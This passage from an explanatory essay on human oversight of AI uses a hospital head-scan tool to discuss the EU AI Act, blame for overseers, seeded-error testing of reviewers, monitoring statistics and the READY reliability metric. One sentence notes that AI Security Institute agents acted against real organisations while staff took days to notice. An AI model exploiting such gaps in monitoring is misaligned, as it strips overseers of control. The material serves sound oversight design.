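They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, and that deployers share the responsibility. The duty could then develop with the evidence, but suppliers would have to interpret conflicting experimental results, such as those on whether people should answer before seeing the AI's advice.

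### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure she was paying attention. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control, so she was the last safeguard. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty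 to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly responsible, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked her to watch for rare failures, a task people are known to do badly, and had few ways to detect when her attention lapsed. Punishing only the driver gives a company little reason to redesign the job.

Human oversight laws could produce more cases like this by ensuring there is always a named person to blame. Article 26 partly guards against this, because an injured patient's lawyer could ask whether the hospital gave the radiologist enough training, authority and support. That protection depends on someone investigating the hospital as well as the person who signed the report.

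### What is the case for a human anyway?

The best defence of a legal duty to keep a human in the loop holds even if reviewers are no more accurate than the AI. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, note that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Someone who loses her benefits or goes to prison may reasonably want another person to hear her, give reasons and answer for the decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

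People can also handle circumstances that the system's designers did not foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claimant whose records conflict, or who is in hardship but has no documents to prove it. An official could phone the claimant and learn that her employer had reported a payment in the wrong month. An AI system that works only from the recorded data would not have this information.

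Contestability, the chance to challenge a decision, also makes the reviewer's job easier. Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. An official who checks every refusal will find that only 5% are mistakes, and she will probably start to skim. Now suppose she reviews only appeals, and that 60% of the wrongly refused people appeal but only 2% of the others do. She gets 490 cases, and 300 of them (about 61%) are mistakes. She has far more time for each case, and the claimant can point out what went wrong.

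Appeals do not help the 200 wrongly refused people in this example who never make one. They may be ill, afraid of officials or unaware that software was involved. Appeals also come too late for a patient whose bleed went untreated. The defence is therefore much stronger for loans, benefits and criminal justice than for head scans, where most patients would presumably choose whichever arrangement missed the fewest bleeds.

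This defence also fits Article 22 of the GDPR better than Article 14 of the AI Act. In-Mind criticises the Act for focusing almost entirely on reducing risk, where the evidence for human oversight is weak, and overlooking benefits such as contestability. A reviewer who signs without reading provides none of these benefits, because she can't give the person a hearing or reasons. The defence therefore justifies a duty to give each case real consideration rather than a duty to have someone present.

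### Should agencies have to prove it first?

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach for the EU.

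Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. A hospital would have to show that its radiologists caught enough of the tool's errors before it relied on them to do so. The drawback is that gathering this evidence would delay the tool's use, which would leave patients worse off if the tool would save lives. A small agency might never be able to afford the studies. The proposal is therefore easier to defend for systems that can lead to someone losing their liberty or income than for all office software.

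US federal guidance has adopted part of this idea. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

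The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a supplier can sometimes assess for itself that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it only supports human judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on these systems, which would then be exempt from the duty to guard against automation bias.

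The American rules are weaker in other respects. They bind federal agencies but not private hospitals, banks or employers, and an administration can replace a memorandum without passing a law. They also lack Green's requirement for public approval, and an agency could test its software thoroughly without testing the people who oversee it.

The AI Act could come closer to Green's first step than its wording about awareness suggests. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard. If courts agree, a supplier would need evidence that overseers catch errors, and could not defend itself just by showing that it warned users and provided a stop button.

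## How is a whole system designed and tested for human oversight?

Suppose a hospital has bought the AI display that did best in experiments, and its radiologist records her own reading of each scan before she sees the AI's. One night, a network fault stops scans from reaching the AI server. A better display could warn her that the server is down, but it would not determine who should return the queue to order of arrival, who may call in a colleague to help, or whether that colleague is available.

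A holistic design covers these questions as well as the radiologist's workload, the targets her managers set and the rules for switching the tool off. It also requires testing the whole system, because a display that works well in an experiment may fail in a department where nobody has time to use it.

### The work and its oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In the hospital, the task layer consists of the job of reading head scans, the AI tool, the radiologists who use it, and the protocols and computer systems they work with. The oversight layer consists of the job of reducing risk, the people who do it, the software that helps them (such as a log of every override), and the hours and reporting lines the hospital gives them.

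Oversight can also be divided by what it acts on. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they cause harm, as a radiologist does when she corrects a draft report. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases, then retraining the tool, changing the display or cutting the workload. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. A hospital needs more than real-time oversight because some faults don't show in any single case. If the tool misses twice as many bleeds on one machine's scans as on another's, a radiologist reading one scan at a time will probably never notice.

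People in all these roles repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the tool marks a calcium deposit as blood, since both look bright on a CT scan. The radiologist compares the mark with the image, judges that acting on it could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need, decides to override it, and corrects the report. She then files a note. A safety officer who finds fifteen such notes since the last software update goes through the same steps on a larger scale, and the clinical lead may suspend the tool for that kind of scan and inform the supplier. Both then monitor whether the problem stops.

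The cycle can break during monitoring if the right information is unavailable, or if the overseer misses or misinterprets it. A log that leaves out which machine took each scan would hide the pattern described above. A warning in the corner of a crowded screen is easy to miss. A radiologist who notices a score of 60% may think it means the bleed is small, when it means the presence of a bleed is uncertain.

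An overseer can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if the action is feasible at that moment. For example, a safety officer with full authority to suspend the tool may have no practical way to do so if the department has cut the staff who could read the queue without it.

### What the overseer needs

The framework builds on the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS also adopted. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

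- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option", as does an override that the rest of the department ignores by default. Exhaustion can destroy an overseer's self-control. Bad job design at a hospital can too, if it makes the work so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the strongest candidates. *Design Considerations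 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could encourage better intentions, though designers may be able to do little about someone with a conflicting interest.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for what happens. If the hospital denies the radiologist any one of these, it can't fairly blame her for the harm. Overseers seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash than people who had one.

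The conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a measure. Anyone who misses a bleed lacked at least one of them, almost by definition, so no failure could count against the theory. Sterz and colleagues also don't say how much of each condition a given job requires, and a hospital can find that out only by testing.

### Who can stop the tool?

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Their version for head scans, much condensed, looks like this:

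| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Radiologists on shift | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| **What they watch** | The tool's flags and scores, against the image and the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing and reporting times | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose |
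| **When** | Continuously, while reading | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | At periodic audits, and after a serious incident |
| **What they can stop** | A single output, by ignoring or overriding it | Use of the tool in the hospital, in part or entirely | Use of the product, by restricting it or withdrawing its certification |

The entries list how often each kind of monitoring happens but not the staff hours it needs, and a senior radiologist who has no time set aside for a monthly audit will do it badly or not at all. The people who can suspend the tool also rely mainly on weekly or monthly reviews, so the hospital has to name someone who can suspend it at any hour. It also has to give that person a switch that both suspends the tool and returns the queue to order of arrival.

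A worse flaw is that the task layer creates the time pressure that constrains the oversight layer, because its goals include a short time to report and its rules include turnaround targets. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 scans in an eight-hour shift, at six minutes each. Agreeing with the tool adds no time, but overriding it adds eight minutes for a second look, a call to a colleague and a discrepancy report. If she overrides it ten times, she loses 80 minutes, or about 13 scans. Managers who rank staff by output will place her well below a colleague who accepted everything.

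Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward rapid acceptance. Sterz and colleagues add that people may avoid overriding a system if they would have to file a report and doubt they could justify the override. Without changing the display, the hospital could leave overridden scans out of its turnaround figures and ask for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances as well as for overrides.

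The evidence for the template itself is limited so far. Members of the research team filled in the examples and reported that doing so helped them find gaps in responsibility, but they did not measure whether anyone caught more errors afterwards.

### Teammate or tool?

Designers also have to decide how the AI should behave towards the person using it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the research on this for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The review committee found significant value in treating a person and an AI system as a team, because designers then have to plan how the two communicate, coordinate and divide the work. It expected such teams to outperform people or AI alone only if people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in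 time.

Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can provide high levels of both human control and automation, whereas on the older scales more of one meant less of the other. A digital camera, for instance, can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. He calls such products "supertools" and rejects the idea of a robot teammate. He also quotes the maker of a surgical robot, which tells patients that the surgeon performs the operation by guiding the instruments from a console.

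*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement over whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who inspired the teammate view, and Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s wanted computers to extend human abilities. The essay collection *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) shows that the disagreement continues.

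The National Academies committee and Shneiderman (2021) both want people to keep authority over the AI. The committee gave ethical and practical reasons. The practical case was partly that AI handled unfamiliar situations badly, and that case has weakened as the technology has improved. Shneiderman puts more weight on human responsibility, which doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

In practice, the difference is who takes the initiative. As a teammate, the bleed detector might detect that the radiologist has skipped part of a scan and alert her, offer to take over routine scans when the queue grows, and adapt its explanations to her habits. As a tool, it would work the same way every time, display its sensitivity setting, and let her preview how changing that setting would affect the flags.

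An AI teammate can help with problems the radiologist doesn't know she has, but it is harder to oversee. If the software keeps changing who does what, testing one arrangement reveals little about the next. People also tend to go along with assistants that argue well, and the committee itself warned against treating people as independent judges of an AI's recommendations. However, the idea of a tool doesn't fit agents well, because nobody guides an agent that works alone for an hour the way a surgeon guides a robot's instruments. For a safety check, predictable behaviour seems the better default. A hospital that wants a more active assistant should test it against the plainer version.

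### Planting errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary cases and count how many they catch. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital could take old scans with known outcomes, show the wrong output with some of them, and mix them into the radiologist's queue. It should never hide a flag on a current patient's scan, and it must ensure that no report on an old scan reaches a ward.

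Suppose she catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. With so few errors, luck matters a lot. An approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share she caught and n is the number of seeded errors. The result is 80% plus or minus 11 points, or roughly 69% to 91%. In the long run, then, she might miss one error in eleven or nearly one in three. To halve the width of the interval, the hospital would need four times as many errors.

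The total can also hide a weakness. If she caught 24 of 25 false flags but only 16 of 25 missed bleeds, her rates were 96% and 64%. The rate for missed bleeds matters far more to patients, and its interval runs from about 45% to 83%.

The hospital also needs to measure separately how often she overrides correct outputs. Suppose the test includes 200 correct outputs and she wrongly overrides eight, or 4% (interval about 1% to 7%). If the tool is right 90% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, the accuracy formula shows that her review improves on the tool as long as she overrides fewer than 8.9% of correct outputs, so it very probably helps. If an update made the tool right 95% of the time, that limit would fall to 4.2%, which is inside the interval, and this test could no longer show whether she was improving on the tool.

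Seeded errors should also resemble the tool's real ones. If an engineer creates missed bleeds by deleting correct flags, many will be easy to spot, because the tool was able to find them. The bleeds it really misses are probably fainter. The hospital can instead use bleeds that the tool has missed on old scans, but at five misses per 1,000 scans, it would need to run the tool on about 5,000 scans to collect 25.

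### Do reviewers behave normally in a test?

A radiologist who knows she is being tested will probably look harder than usual. Testing in secret would avoid this, but staff who found out might feel tricked and start suspecting that every odd case is a test. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that seeded errors will appear throughout the year, without saying when. The hospital can also compare how long radiologists spend on each scan during test periods and in ordinary weeks. If they spend much longer during testing, the measured catch rate is probably higher than their usual one.

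Seeding also makes errors more common, and people object more readily when they expect errors. The invented tool misses five bleeds per 1,000 scans, so adding 25 per 1,000 would make missed bleeds six times as frequent. Adding five per 1,000 would double the rate, but the test would take five times as long to include the same number of seeded errors.

This effect can be useful. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which training with system errors helped people recognise them later, and regularly seeding errors might similarly keep radiologists alert. The 80% would then apply to a department that keeps planting errors, and the hospital could not assume that the figure would hold if it stopped.

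If managers use the results to punish every miss, radiologists can protect themselves by overriding the AI more often. This is another reason to measure how often radiologists change a correct AI answer to a wrong one, since a rise would reveal the problem.

### Trials, drills and monitoring

Seeded errors test a person's review, but they don't show whether patients do better. To find out, the hospital could first run the tool without showing its output to the radiologists, and compare that output with their reports. This measures the tool and the radiologists separately. The hospital could then randomly assign shifts to work with or without the tool, and compare missed bleeds, unnecessary treatment and delays. The trial has to involve ordinary staff with their usual queues, because laboratory tests of a device can't predict problems such as British general practices leaving their AI stethoscopes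 largely unused.

Drills can test the parts of the system that rarely operate. The hospital could disconnect the AI server at an agreed time, with extra staff standing by, and measure how long it takes for someone to notice and how long it takes to restore the old reading order. Both delays matter, as shown when the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real organisations and staff took days to notice but then reacted quickly.

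After launch, the hospital has to watch for changes in the tool, the patients and the staff. The tool normally flags 140 of every 1,000 scans. If it flagged only 105 of the next 1,000, a drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. It could mean that the hospital is seeing fewer bleeds or that the tool is missing more of them, so someone has to look at the scans to find out.

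A small audit may not settle it either. The radiologists' reports show the bleeds that the tool missed and they caught, but not those that both missed. Suppose two in every 1,000 unflagged scans contain a bleed that both missed. A senior radiologist who rechecks 100 unflagged scans a month will find none in 82% of months. If the rate doubled, she would still find none in 67% of months. The hospital would learn more by also tracing patients who come back with a bleed, although this takes longer and misses anyone who goes elsewhere.

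### Reporting reliability and the work it takes

Any system can look reliable if people check enough of its output. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose reporting a system's reliability together with the amount of human review needed to achieve it. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

They demonstrate their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), on agents that finish each case and state how confident they are. The organisation accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and has a person review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

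R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases it accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The organisation sets a target for R and uses half of its test cases to find a confidence level that meets the target, with a margin for error, at the lowest cost. It then fixes that level and tries it on the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if a cautious estimate, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, still reaches the target.

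Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. For the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. A buyer who compared only accuracy could pay for nearly 100 extra reviews per 1,000 cases.

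Other results show why the second half of the cases matters. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the cautious estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which sorted its answers so coarsely that it could qualify only if people reviewed every case.

The main weakness is the value of h. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases right, but nobody reviewed them. They report that h could fall to about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4 before each arrangement failed. If real reviewers were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5's arrangement would qualify. The 90% assumption may well be too high, since the cases an agent is least confident about are probably hard for people too.

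The target was also only slightly above the 75.7% that the best systems achieved alone. At a target of 85%, every system tested on this task needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

A hospital could replace the assumed 90% with a rate from its own tests, and Chatrath and colleagues advise using the lower end of the interval. The result applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of cases tested. If the agent, its tools or the patients change materially, the hospital has to repeat the test.

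### What if the tests fail?

If the hospital keeps adjusting the display and repeating the test until reviewers catch enough errors, a design may pass by luck. Suppose it requires a catch rate of 80% and tries five designs, each with a long-run catch rate of 70%. With 50 seeded errors per test, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one design will pass. For the same reason, Chatrath and colleagues don't allow anyone to retune an arrangement on the cases that decide whether it qualifies. The hospital should set its pass mark in advance and use fresh cases for every attempt.

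The hospital could limit which scans the tool is used on. Gaube and colleagues note that such tools do worse on scans with movement or changes left by surgery, among other conditions. Radiologists could read those scans unaided, and the hospital would then retest the tool on the rest.

If radiologists miss errors because they lack time, another option is to slow the work down, for instance by capping the number of scans per hour. In an emergency department, however, the delay could do more harm than the missed errors.

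The hospital could add an independent check, such as a second radiologist who doesn't see the first one's report. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% will get past both. If the second catches half of what the first missed, 10% will. The hospital should therefore measure how many errors the second check catches that the first missed. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, would have caught almost nothing that its automated check missed.

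If none of this makes patients safer than they would be without the tool, the hospital should not deploy it. The hospital should compare the tool with current practice, in which radiologists miss some bleeds and urgent scans wait in the queue for hours, so a tool with imperfect oversight may still be worth having. Before launch, the hospital should also decide what would make it withdraw the tool, and it should keep enough radiologists in practice to read the whole queue as soon as the tool is withdrawn.
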